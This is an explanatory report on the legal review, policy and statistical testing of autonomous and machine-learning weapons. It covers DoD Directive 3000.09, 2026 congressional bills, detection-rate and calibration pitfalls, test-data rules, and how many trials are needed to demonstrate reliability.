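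Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Identifying a tank with 94% confidence does not involve this comparison. The reviewer therefore asks who makes the comparison, what information they use, and whether their judgement will still hold when the weapon strikes, which may be an hour after launch.

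As precautions, attackers must verify their targets as far as is feasible, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The reviewer asks what the crew can see, whether they can stop the weapon, and how close to impact they can still do so.

The Protocol has no separate rule on predictability, but a reviewer can't answer the other questions without foreseeing what the weapon will do. For a conventional shell, tables of range and blast effects provide much of this information. For a weapon that uses machine learning, the reviewer depends on test results broken down by terrain, weather, target and enemy countermeasures, and has to treat the weapon's behaviour in untested conditions as largely unknown.

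The rules on proportionality and precautions usually concern the commander who plans an attack. Reviewers don't assess a rifle against them, because the soldier weighs civilian harm before firing. When a weapon chooses its target after launch, the commander has to make that judgment earlier and with less information. The reviewer then has to ask whether a commander could know enough at launch to comply with the law. If this is possible in some places but not others, the review should set conditions on use.

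### When a changed weapon needs a new review

Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon needs both senior approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. Legal reviews must also cover modifications.

It is hard to say when the algorithm in a machine-learning weapon has changed substantially. If engineers retrain a recogniser on 5,000 winter images, the program code and the list of targets may stay the same, but nearly all the weights change, and the new version may miss vehicles that the old one found. A reviewer who compared only the code would see no change, while one who compared only the weights would treat every retrained version as a new weapon. For both checks, reviewers need to know whether the weapon's behaviour has changed in a way that undermines the earlier findings,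 and engineers can find that out only by repeating tests, including tests on summer images.

Changing a weapon's target type can mean reassessing whether its use is lawful, even if the software stays the same. If a force adds trucks to the target list, the recogniser could identify every truck correctly and still lead to unlawful attacks, because civilians commonly drive trucks, unlike tanks, and a truck's appearance often doesn't show whether it is a military objective. Moving a weapon from open country to a town raises a similar difficulty, since more civilians will be near any target and the background will differ from the test images.

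The enemy can also make a review out of date. If it starts using decoys or moves its vehicles in among refugees, the evidence behind the approval no longer reflects the conditions in which the weapon is used. The directive addresses this by listing countermeasures among the relevant changes and by requiring monitoring after fielding.

Before a weapon is fielded, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, but a substantial reprogramming can send the weapon back to three of the department's most senior officials. The directive does not resolve this conflict. One reasonable solution is to approve a range of changes in advance. Officials and lawyers could agree that engineers may retrain the recogniser for the same targets and terrain as long as it passes a fixed set of tests, and that any new target type needs a fresh review.

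### A loitering munition under both checks

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. This one carries a camera and a recogniser trained to detect armoured vehicles. The original version sends each detection to an operator, who looks at the image and confirms or rejects the target. The force later considers an update that would let the munition attack without confirmation, mainly because enemy jamming keeps cutting the radio link.

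If a person must confirm each target, the munition is semi-autonomous, since it attacks only vehicles that a person has selected. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, doesn't count loitering munitions as autonomous weapons if they wait to engage a target designated by a person. The munition needs no senior review, provided that it has no autonomous mode. If the manufacturer has included a setting that lets it select targets on its own when the link fails, the exemption doesn't apply, even if the unit promises to leave the setting off.

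The legal reviewer examines what the operator contributes, and so asks whether an operator can tell an armoured personnel carrier from an armoured ambulance on a small, shaking video image. The law protects the ambulance, and a recogniser trained on hull shapes may not distinguish the two. The reviewer also needs to know whether the munition reliably dives at the confirmed vehicle rather than the one beside it, and how late the operator can call off the attack.

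If the update removes the operator's confirmation, the munition becomes autonomous, even though the airframe, warhead and recogniser stay the same. It then needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. An abort button for the operator would not remove this requirement, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover defence and this munition searches for targets. Having a commander select "all enemy tanks" in advance would not remove it either, because the directive does not accept a type of vehicle as a specific target group.

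The officials would want evidence that the munition stays within the area and time a commander sets, copes with decoys and jamming, and stops when it cannot meet those limits. The lawyers now have to find the operator's contribution elsewhere. The munition cannot determine whether a tank's crew is surrendering, and it will not detect a school bus beside the target unless someone trained it to.

The share of a weapon's attacks that hit civilian vehicles depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the recogniser detects 80% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones, and that there are enough munitions to attack every detection. With *A* armoured and *C* civilian vehicles in the area, the share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles is 0.005*C* / (0.005*C* + 0.8*A*). The table compares two areas, with and without an operator who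 confirms every correct detection and rejects nine out of ten false ones.

| | Armoured vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front line (20 armoured, 400 civilian), no operator | 16 | 2 | 11% |
| Front line, with operator | 16 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Rear area (2 armoured, 2,000 civilian), no operator | 1.6 | 10 | 86% |
| Rear area, with operator | 1.6 | 1 | 38% |

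The recogniser is equally accurate in all four rows. In the rear area, most of the vehicles it hit without an operator would be civilian, and a reviewer could hardly approve it for that use. Having an operator confirm each detection cuts the errors by a factor of ten, but more than a third of the attacks there would still be wrong. If the operator approved detections out of habit, errors would rise back towards the level without an operator.

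International law sets no percentage above which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, so the reviewer can't decide from such a table alone. A sensible outcome would be to approve the updated munition only for use against armour in an area that civilians have left, for a short period and after recent reconnaissance. Commanders under pressure might not respect those conditions, so the reviewer should probably ask for software that enforces limits on area and flight time.

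### Proposals to put the limits into law

Directive 3000.09 is department policy, but in 2026 several members of Congress, most of them Democrats, tried to put limits on military AI into law. Five senators introduced bills in May and June, according to an article in the law journal Just Security, which describes the bills as one of the first serious congressional efforts to set safeguards for military AI. The senators wanted to influence the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

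Some of the bills would ban particular uses of AI. Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) lists three prohibited uses, the first of which is launching or detonating nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would prohibit AI in nuclear launches and in the surveillance of Americans, and would bar most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. A ban on most fully autonomous weapons would probably make the updated loitering munition illegal wherever the force used it.

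Senator Adam Schiff instead proposed detailed design rules in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The bill would extend senior review to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting, with listed exceptions. Weapons would have to record target data, decision logic and operator actions for later investigation. An uncrewed weapon that lost communications could engage only targets that an operator had already chosen. That rule would remove the main military reason for updating the munition.

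Parts of Schiff's bill would be hard to apply. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the directive's wording is "select and engage". The munition with confirmation identifies tanks by itself, so it would count as autonomous, yet the bill also lists identifying potential targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. The bill makes a "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Read literally, this definition could mean a general far from the fighting, who would also have to review any attack on a previously unauthorised target.

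On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with a milder set of rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the language came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Much of the rest came from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Kelly aims to keep human authority over lethal force.

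The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it involves. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must supply them with monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The draft would write the senior review into law, add test criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Yet in the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A munition that keeps searching for targets after it loses its radio link would be hard to reconcile with the requirements for supervision and manual control, although the committee did not ban such weapons.

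The draft would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The testing duty would have limited effect unless Congress rejected much of that cut.

The strongest argument for legislation is that a law would be harder to change than a directive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the directive's key phrase is undefined and that the department can rewrite the policy at any time without a vote in Congress. The order to revise the policy within 90 days and then review it yearly shows how quickly the rules could change. A law would also give Congress a standard it could hold the department to. It would not by itself make the key phrase clearer,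 since the committee draft keeps the word "appropriate".

Opponents of tight limits point to Ukraine, where jamming can disable drones that need a constant link to an operator. They argue that a law forbidding drones to continue without that link might leave American forces with weapons that fail when they are most needed. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement with autonomous systems. Its evidence is weaker than its conclusion, because CSIS says in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS also proposes experimenting during training and exercises, which is compatible with most of the bills' limits on weapons in combat.

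CSIS does want the directive's definition to name headquarters software explicitly. Such software can now combine sensor data, choose targets and assign drones to them. If nobody reviews its choices, the software is selecting targets even though each drone merely flies where it is sent. The definition arguably covers this already, but CSIS says people still apply it to the drone or missile. In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that lawmakers also want rules for the decision-support systems that the military used to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Such rules would close a gap, because an operator who confirms targets from a list has little influence over what the software left off it.

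By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new text dated 8 December, refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the chambers. The bill's titles on procurement and on research and testing include standards for autonomous counter-drone weapons, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a repository for test and evaluation. They contain no general rule on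 human judgment over the use of force, though one could appear in a later title. The bill had not yet been introduced at that point, so none of the Senate committee's limits had become law.

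## Choosing requirements and test data

The officials who approve a weapon and the lawyers who review it depend on test results, which help them only if someone decided beforehand what would count as failing. Suppose an air base asks for a system that "reliably detects hostile drones in all weather". If testers measure a detection rate of 70%, they cannot say whether the system met the requirement, and the supplier can blame every miss on an unusual drone or an exceptional storm.

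### Writing a requirement that a test can fail

A testable requirement states the task, the measure, the pass mark, the approved operating conditions and what the system may do outside them. The table shows the air base's request rewritten in this form, with invented figures. The detector sorts radar tracks. Each track is the path of one object that the radar follows over time.

| Part | Vague version | Testable version |
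|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect hostile drones | Alert the operator to any fixed-wing or rotary-wing drone of 1 to 25 kg that is not on the base's own flight list, at least 30 seconds before it reaches the fence |
| Approved operating conditions | All weather | Within 3 km of the base, day and night, in wind up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 mm an hour, with birds and civil aircraft present |
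| Measure | Reliability | Share of such drones that cause a timely alert, and number of false alerts in 24 hours |
| Pass mark | High | At least 95%, and at most 20 |
| Outside those conditions | Not mentioned | Warn the operator within 5 seconds, keep showing the raw tracks and send nothing to a weapon |

The task no longer includes the word "hostile" because a radar can measure how an object moves but not why somebody launched it. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) divides defence against drones into seven steps and separates identifying a drone's type from judging its intent. Testers can score a comparison with a flight list, but they would have to guess the correct answer if a detector had to judge intent.

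The last row matters more to an air force than to an airline. The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) contrasts war, where an enemy changes operating conditions on purpose, with civil aviation, where they change slowly and with notice. A military system will probably face conditions it was not approved for. Engineers can add software that detects when this happens and switches to a backup or a reduced mode, but that software can miss the change, so it needs its own pass mark.

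Testers should see a draft requirement before anyone signs it. Traditionally they check that it is testable in principle. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also asks them to check that they could run a workable test programme. A limit of one false alert a year is testable in principle, but confirming it could take years of recordings. Testers cannot try every condition, and results in one may not carry over to another, so the requirement has to name the conditions that matter most to the base.

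### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate *d*, or recall, is the share of real drones that cause an alert. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of other objects that cause one. Suppose the radar produces 10,000 tracks a day, of which 20 are hostile drones, and the detector has a *d* of 95% and an *f* of 2%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones | 19 | 1 | 20 |
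| Everything else | about 200 | about 9,780 | 9,980 |

Of about 219 alerts, 19 are correct, a precision of 9%. The operator gets an alert every six or seven minutes around the clock. The detector reaches the required 95% but produces ten times as many false alerts as the requirement allows.

The cause is rarity, as with the loitering munition in the rear area. If *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile drones, precision equals *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), and here *p* is 0.002. A supplier who tests the same detector on equal numbers of drones and other objects will report a precision of 98%, which is correct for that test set but badly misleading for the base. For half the alerts at the base to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.19%.

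Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less useful here. This detector is right about 98.0% of the time, but one that never raised an alert would be right 99.8% of the time and miss every drone. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025), which accompanies the white paper, warns that accuracy suits balanced data but not data in which one class is rare.

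A base can probably tolerate 200 false alerts a day if each one turns a camera towards the object for a few seconds, but if each one launches an interceptor, the base will soon run out of interceptors. The pass mark should therefore depend on what an alert sets off. The system also has to meet the limits for detection rate and false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Otherwise a supplier could quote the detection rate at a low threshold and the false-alarm rate at a high one.

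The requirement also needs to specify the unit of counting. If the 2% applied to each radar update instead of each track, a bird that the radar updates 60 times would have a 70% chance of causing at least one false alert, assuming the errors were independent. Averaging over many updates can also help a detector, since one wrong frame in a video may do no harm, while a wrong reading of a single photograph makes the result wrong. The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) uses the example of video and photographs to argue that measures should fit the use.

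### Whether confidence scores mean what they seem to

A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if about 80% of the tracks with a score of 0.8 are drones and the same holds for every other score, so that *P*(drone | score = *s*) = *s*. To check this, testers group tracks with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its share of drones. If 100 tracks have scores near 0.9 and only 60 are drones, the detector is overconfident, and an operator who relies on the scores will trust it too much.

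Calibration can fail when the mix of objects changes, even if the detector stays the same. On a test set with equal numbers of drones and other objects, a correct score of 0.9 means that the track's features are nine times as common among drones as among other objects. At the base there are 499 other objects for every drone, so the odds that a track with those features is a drone are 9 to 499, a probability below 2%. The supplier can correct for this if the mix at the base is known, but the mix will change on the day of an attack.

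Rain and motion blur can also make a detector assign high confidence to wrong answers, according to the European Defence Agency. A single calibration figure for all weather can hide this, because overconfidence in rain and underconfidence on clear days may cancel out. Testers should check calibration separately for each important condition.

### How test data mislead

**Overlap with training data.** The Swedish vehicle detector's score fell when researchers used completely separate videos for training and testing. Its earlier score may have been inflated by test frames nearly identical to those in the training data. Drone tracks can cause the same problem, since one flight can produce hundreds of similar track segments. Testers should split the data by flight, day and site, then search for near-duplicates between the training and test sets.

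Test data can leave out night, a season, a sensor position or a type of drone, and the score won't reveal the gap. Simulation can fill gaps, especially for rare and dangerous events, but someone has to show that the simulated tracks resemble real ones. The enemy's countermeasures are the hardest condition to cover, and the European white paper treats them inconsistently. One chapter describes an enemy hiding its missile batteries under vegetation overnight, after which a detector stops finding them. Another treats deception, such as painting tanks pink, as a remote concern while machines still lack basic skills. The first view is safer for testers because camouflage is cheap and has long been used.

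**Doubtful labels.** A person looking at a distant radar track may not know whether it was a drone or a gull. When drones are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort the measured detection rate. If labellers mistakenly mark 0.5% of the 9,980 other tracks as drones, the test set will contain 20 real drones and about 50 false ones, and a detector that finds 95% of the real drones will score about 29%. Labelling can also make the score too high. If labellers look only at tracks on which an earlier detector raised an alert, they never see the drones it missed, and a new detector that misses the same drones will still score very well. Flying known drones with position recorders avoids much of this trouble but costs more.

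**Choices made after seeing results.** Suppose a detector truly finds 80% of drones and the pass mark is 85%. In a test with 100 drones, it has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. A supplier who runs ten such tests, each with different drones, and reports only the best has about a 75% chance of showing a pass. Choosing the most favourable measure, moving the threshold or dropping "unusable" recordings after the test also raises the chance of showing a pass. People can make these choices honestly. An engineer who removes a day of bad recordings may believe that the radar was faulty, but may not have looked as hard for faults on the good days.

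### Registering the test beforehand

P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the result the researcher wanted. Janssens and Middeldorp, of Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, apply the idea to counter-drone systems and call it "probability hacking". They propose that whoever puts a machine-learning product on the market should register the research design in advance, register later updates, and explain how they chose and curated the data. They ran no experiment and base their case on two invented scenarios.

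In the first example, a start-up wins a civil security tender because its radar detector scores best in both urban and rural tests. The start-up had trained and checked the detector only on fixed-wing drones and did not mention this. Attackers then send a rotary-wing drone to a large public event, and the detector misses it. Janssens and Middeldorp write that an open research design would have prevented this. That would have worked only if someone at the security authority had read the design and noticed the gap. The start-up could have registered a fixed-wing test, followed the plan exactly and sold the same detector. A requirement that named both types of drone would have exposed the weakness more directly, as would a few test flights with a rotary-wing drone.

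The second scenario involves deliberate manipulation. A military buyer demands 85% accuracy, and the manufacturer delivers it but refuses to reveal the research design, citing trade secrets. The training data came only from clear, dry weather, and an employee had tweaked the data until the accuracy figure was high enough. In a hailstorm the system triggers too early, the defenders have no time to reload, and the attackers destroy the base. Registration would have obliged the manufacturer to declare the weather conditions before the sale, but the employee could have falsified the data just as easily under a registered plan.

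Registration does not address the buyer's other mistake, which was to require 85% accuracy from a detector of rare objects. A detector that never raises an alert could meet that requirement. A buyer needs a detection rate that is both high and trustworthy. Janssens and Middeldorp criticise buyers who equate responsible AI with high accuracy, and argue that a trustworthy figure matters more than a high one, but a correctly measured detection rate of 40% may still leave the base undefended.

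They also consider probability hacking very difficult or even impossible to discover afterwards. This is too pessimistic about detecting poor performance, which the buyer could have found by running the finished detector on its own recordings of hail, without knowing how the manufacturer trained it. It is much harder to discover who changed which data and when, and a registered history would help investigators do that.

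Registration is most useful for the final acceptance test. Developers need freedom to try many versions while they build a detector, and registering every experiment would slow them for little gain. Before the acceptance test, the tester and supplier could fix the following in writing:

- the exact version of the model and its alert threshold;
- the source of the test data and the rules for labelling and excluding recordings;
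- the measures, the pass marks and the conditions to report separately;
- the number of attempts and what happens after a failure.

An independent office could hold the plan under seal, which would protect both the military's secrets and the supplier's. Anyone could still change the plan, but the change would be visible and they would have to give a reason for it.

### American rules for training and test data

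The United States relies more on test data that the developer never sees. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of systems that use AI. It took effect in December 2024, and the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, recorded no changes to it as of July 2026. The manual focuses on supervised learning and does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so it covers the drone detector but not a language model that drafts plans.

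The manual distinguishes four datasets. One of them, the "validation dataset", is for developers and has little to do with validating a system for its users.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model; never for judging operational performance | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model learns and adjusting the settings that control learning | Developers, with access for testers |
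| Test | Finding the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance on new data | Testers, and never the developers |

The independent test set must not share any items with the other three sets. It must represent operational conditions, draw on existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, and allow for false or faulty inputs. It should include examples both similar to and different from the training data, to test whether the model can handle change. For the drone detector, the set could include familiar quadcopters in light rain and a new type of drone in sleet.

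The manager of the purchasing programme and the test organisations jointly set up a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. The testers hold back their part of that data. They must also get access to the training data and the model's technical specifications so they can confirm that the training and test data do not overlap. The manual tells testers to help write this access into the contract. A supplier that refused access after the sale by citing trade secrets, as in the hailstorm scenario, would then be in breach of contract.

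Each programme's test strategy must include data cards, which record where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it, and model cards, which record what a model can do and where it performs badly. The strategy must also give measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and explain how the programme will derive others. The examples do not include calibration, so a tester who wants it measured has to ask for it. Test organisations carry out approved plans, which gives some of the protection of registering a test in advance, although the manual does not expressly forbid changing a threshold after seeing results.

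The Department of Defense sets no minimum size for the independent set and allows it to consist entirely of synthetic data. Reusing the set also weakens the test, because each time testers report a failure and developers repair it, the developers learn something about the hidden data. After enough rounds, they may be fitting the model to that data without ever having seen it. Under the manual, testers may enlarge the set over time, which is a partial remedy. They could also retire old recordings and limit how much detail they report back.

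### The European Defence Agency's framework

European Union members have no common counterpart to the American manual. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The European Defence Agency, which helps member states cooperate on defence, offers the white paper and its annexes as "food for thought". EU defence ministries approved the text on 9 December 2024, according to the catalogue entry *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* by Costa Giraldo, De Jonge and colleagues. Their approval created no commitment or obligation for member states. A ministry in Sweden or elsewhere can ignore the framework, borrow from it, or make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

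Volunteers from industry, universities and some ministries wrote it, including staff of Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. These staff know the engineering well, but their employers would have to meet any rules that followed. Janssens also helped write it, so its support for careful documentation is not independent of her paper on probability hacking.

The framework starts with a risk analysis, which the buyer and supplier should complete before the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design. For each risk, they describe the possible damage, choose properties to measure and plan a countermeasure. For example, leakage between training and test data can make the detector look better than it will be in the field. The countermeasure is to write rules for dividing the data and then test for leakage. During verification and validation, testers measure whether the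 countermeasures worked, and those responsible decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

The 45 properties, which range from accuracy to sovereignty, are the weakest part. At least eight, including autonomy and observability, have no measure. Robustness means maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no finite test can confirm, so a contract that copied this wording would have the same problem as one that specified "all weather". Reliability is more useful, because the European Defence Agency breaks it down into five parts that could each have their own pass mark: performance on familiar data, performance on slightly different data, recognition of very different data, calibration, and resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered.

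The European Defence Agency's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025) divides development into ten levels, with a review at the end of each.

| Level | Data | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | None needed | Whether the mathematics is sound and the idea useful |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | A representative sample, real or synthetic | The rigour of the first experiments |
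| 2. Proof of principle | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Whether repeatable results support the claims |
| 3. Systems development | Much the same, with some set aside as standard tests | Software quality and records of versions |
| 4. Proof of concept | Real, representative data | Benefit in a real application and quality of the data |
| 5. AI capability | As at level 4, on a larger scale | Why developers chose their test scenarios, and the risk in those they left out |
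| 6. Application | Extra examples meant to provoke errors | Code, product requirements and data handling |
| 7. Integration | A fixed "golden" set for checking every version | Tests of the whole chain from sensor to output |
| 8. System ready | Automatic records of inputs and performance | Whether the system meets its specifications and should enter service |
| 9. Monitoring | Data from use | Drift, outdated performance and needed changes |

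Real data become compulsory only at level 4, so a ministry that pays for the first three levels may own a well-documented detector that has never processed a track from a real drone. Engineers also often shrink a model to fit the small processor in a vehicle or radar, which can change its outputs. The European Defence Agency therefore calls for verification on the development computers and again on the equipment that will go into service.

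Any change to a system in use sends it back to level 7 or earlier. This guards against updates that fix one fault and cause another, but it conflicts with the white paper's example of camouflaged missile batteries, in which engineers have to retrain the detector overnight for a mission the next day. The agency acknowledges that repeating the whole cycle may take too long and says that "new approaches need to be invented". The golden set helps in part, because engineers can run it overnight to check that the new version still finds what the old one found. But it contains no batteries under fresh vegetation, so somebody would have to collect and label such images in the same few hours, and keep some of them from the people doing the retraining.

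## How much testing is enough

A drone detector that succeeds in ten trials out of ten may still be poor, because a detector that misses one drone in ten on average would get the same result about 35% of the time. An air base needs to know how many trials would make such luck unlikely, and a force often can't afford to fly that many.

### Counting trials without a failure

Let *R* be the reliability that the base requires, meaning the long-run share of trials in which the detector raises a timely alert. A detector whose true reliability is exactly *R* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability *R*ⁿ, and a worse detector has a smaller chance. The base wants this chance to be at most 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level:

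*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so turns the inequality round, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the base needs 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9% reliability, it needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the tolerable failure rate gives the approximate number of trials.

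A 95% confidence level means that a detector below the required level would pass the test no more than one time in 20, not that the detector has a 95% chance of being good enough.

| Required reliability | Trials if no failure is allowed | Trials if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A test that allows one failure needs more trials, but a good system is more likely to pass it. A detector that is 99.9% reliable, with a tenth of the failure rate that a 99% requirement allows, has only a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. It has a 92% chance of completing 473 trials with at most one miss. The tester has to choose between these tests beforehand. If a tester plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 whenever there is one failure, a detector that is exactly 99% reliable will pass about 7.6%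 of the time instead of 5%.

Showing that a failure is very rare can take an impractical amount of testing. To show that an aircraft crashes less than once in a million flight hours, testers would need about three million hours without a crash, or one aircraft flying day and night for some 340 years.

### When every condition must pass

Suppose the base expects attacks in six kinds of conditions: clear days, clear nights, rain, fog, snow and jamming. If testers spread 300 trials evenly across them and see no failures, they have good evidence of 99% reliability for that mix. But they have only 50 trials for each condition, which support a reliability of about 94%. A detector that misses 2% of drones in snow has a 36% chance of getting through the snow trials without a miss.

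To show 99% reliability in every condition, the base needs 6 × 299 = 1,794 trials without a failure. At ten trials a day, that takes about six months, and it has to snow on 30 of those days. Even a detector that is 99.9% reliable in all six conditions would pass only about 17% of the time. Allowing one failure in each condition raises its chance of passing to about 60%, but also raises the number of trials to 2,838.

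The base could accept a lower pass mark where a miss would do less harm. It could also leave snow out of the approved operating conditions and post human observers when it snows. Both are better than averaging the six results, which would hide the weakness in snow from the people who have to rely on the detector in that weather.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use and that the system stays the same throughout.

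Trials flown under the same conditions are not independent. Thirty drones flown on one calm afternoon meet the same wind, light and birds, so a detector that finds the first will probably find the rest. As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per day and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same day. With a correlation of 0.2, 300 trials flown over ten days count as about 44 independent ones, which support 93% reliability instead of 99%. In war, failures cluster even more, because an enemy who finds a gap in the detector's coverage will send the next drones through it.

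Representative trials have the same mix of easy and hard cases as real use. For example, a detector might find 99.9% of drones in easy cases and 91% in hard ones. If one trial in ten is hard, its overall reliability is about 99%. If the enemy attacks in hard conditions half the time, the same detector's reliability drops to about 95.5%, and it misses between four and five times as many drones.

A change in the system can invalidate earlier trials. John Tirpak reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine in February 2025 that hundreds of flight hours in prototypes of the T-7A trainer could not be used to judge its operational effectiveness, because Boeing had changed the design so much. Learned systems may change far more often than aircraft do. Strictly, every retraining resets the count of successful trials to zero, so a detector retrained each month would need 299 new trials a month. Testers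 can argue that old results still apply to the new version, but that is an engineering judgement with no basis in the formula.

Recordings are useful for testing a detector, since testers can replay thousands of old tracks to a new version in an afternoon. Recordings help much less with a system that steers, because if a new autopilot turns left where the old one turned right, the recording doesn't contain what its sensors would have picked up after the turn.

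### Getting by with fewer live trials

Officials at the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) have concluded that the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". Testers therefore supplement live trials in several ways.

**Simulation** lets testers run a scenario thousands of times and include weather or enemy weapons that they cannot arrange on a range. The US Army's test command models its vehicle ranges digitally for this reason, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Developers of air-combat agents also depend on simulation for training, because real flight data are scarce, expensive and often classified. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that simulation's usefulness depends on its fidelity, because the more closely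 the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons match real ones, the more of its learning an agent retains in a real aircraft.

To check a simulator's fidelity, testers can predict the results of some scenarios in the simulator, fly the same scenarios live and compare. They learn more from measurements such as the range at first detection than from counting successes. Sixty live trials without a failure support a reliability of only about 95%, so they cannot confirm a simulator's figure of 99.9%, even one based on a million runs. More simulated runs reduce random error but repeat any mistake in the model. The check is also weakest in conditions too dangerous or rare to fly, where testers most need simulation.

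**Systematic coverage of combinations** makes better use of a small number of trials. Six factors with three settings each, such as weather, light, drone type, height, speed and background, have 729 combinations. About a dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once, such as snow with low sun, or low sun with a small quadcopter. This finds failures that happen whenever two particular settings occur together.

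A learned system may fail only some of the time, though. If it misses one drone in ten when snow and low sun coincide, a single trial of that pair will probably not reveal the problem. Some failures also occur only when three or more settings combine, or when a factor nobody listed is present. Pairwise coverage is therefore best used to search for weak spots, which testers can then examine with repeated trials.

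**A simpler safety system** can take over when the learned one is about to breach a safety limit. In the classic design, called Simplex, a monitor detects the imminent breach and switches control to a backup that engineers have verified is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the main controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the main controller's whole job, so it can be simple enough to verify.

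Abrupt switching can ruin a demanding manoeuvre, so engineers have built systems that intervene more gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one on a modified F-16. Let *h*(*x*) be the margin between the aircraft's state *x* and a limit, such as a minimum height. It is negative once the aircraft breaks the limit. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a backup manoeuvre began at once, and finds the smallest value of *h* along it. It also checks that the manoeuvre would end in a safe condition, such as level flight. A number *λ* sets how far the backup overrides the pilot. At *λ* = 0 the pilot's command passes through unchanged, at *λ* = 1 the backup replaces it, and in between the system blends the two.

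In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, height and area, even when the pilot tried to break them. Fourteen successes on their own would support a reliability of only about 81%. The case for the system rests mainly on a mathematical proof, which holds as long as the model of the aircraft is accurate and the backup manoeuvre works. The flights tested the system with a human pilot, although Singletary and colleagues designed it to supervise AI as well.

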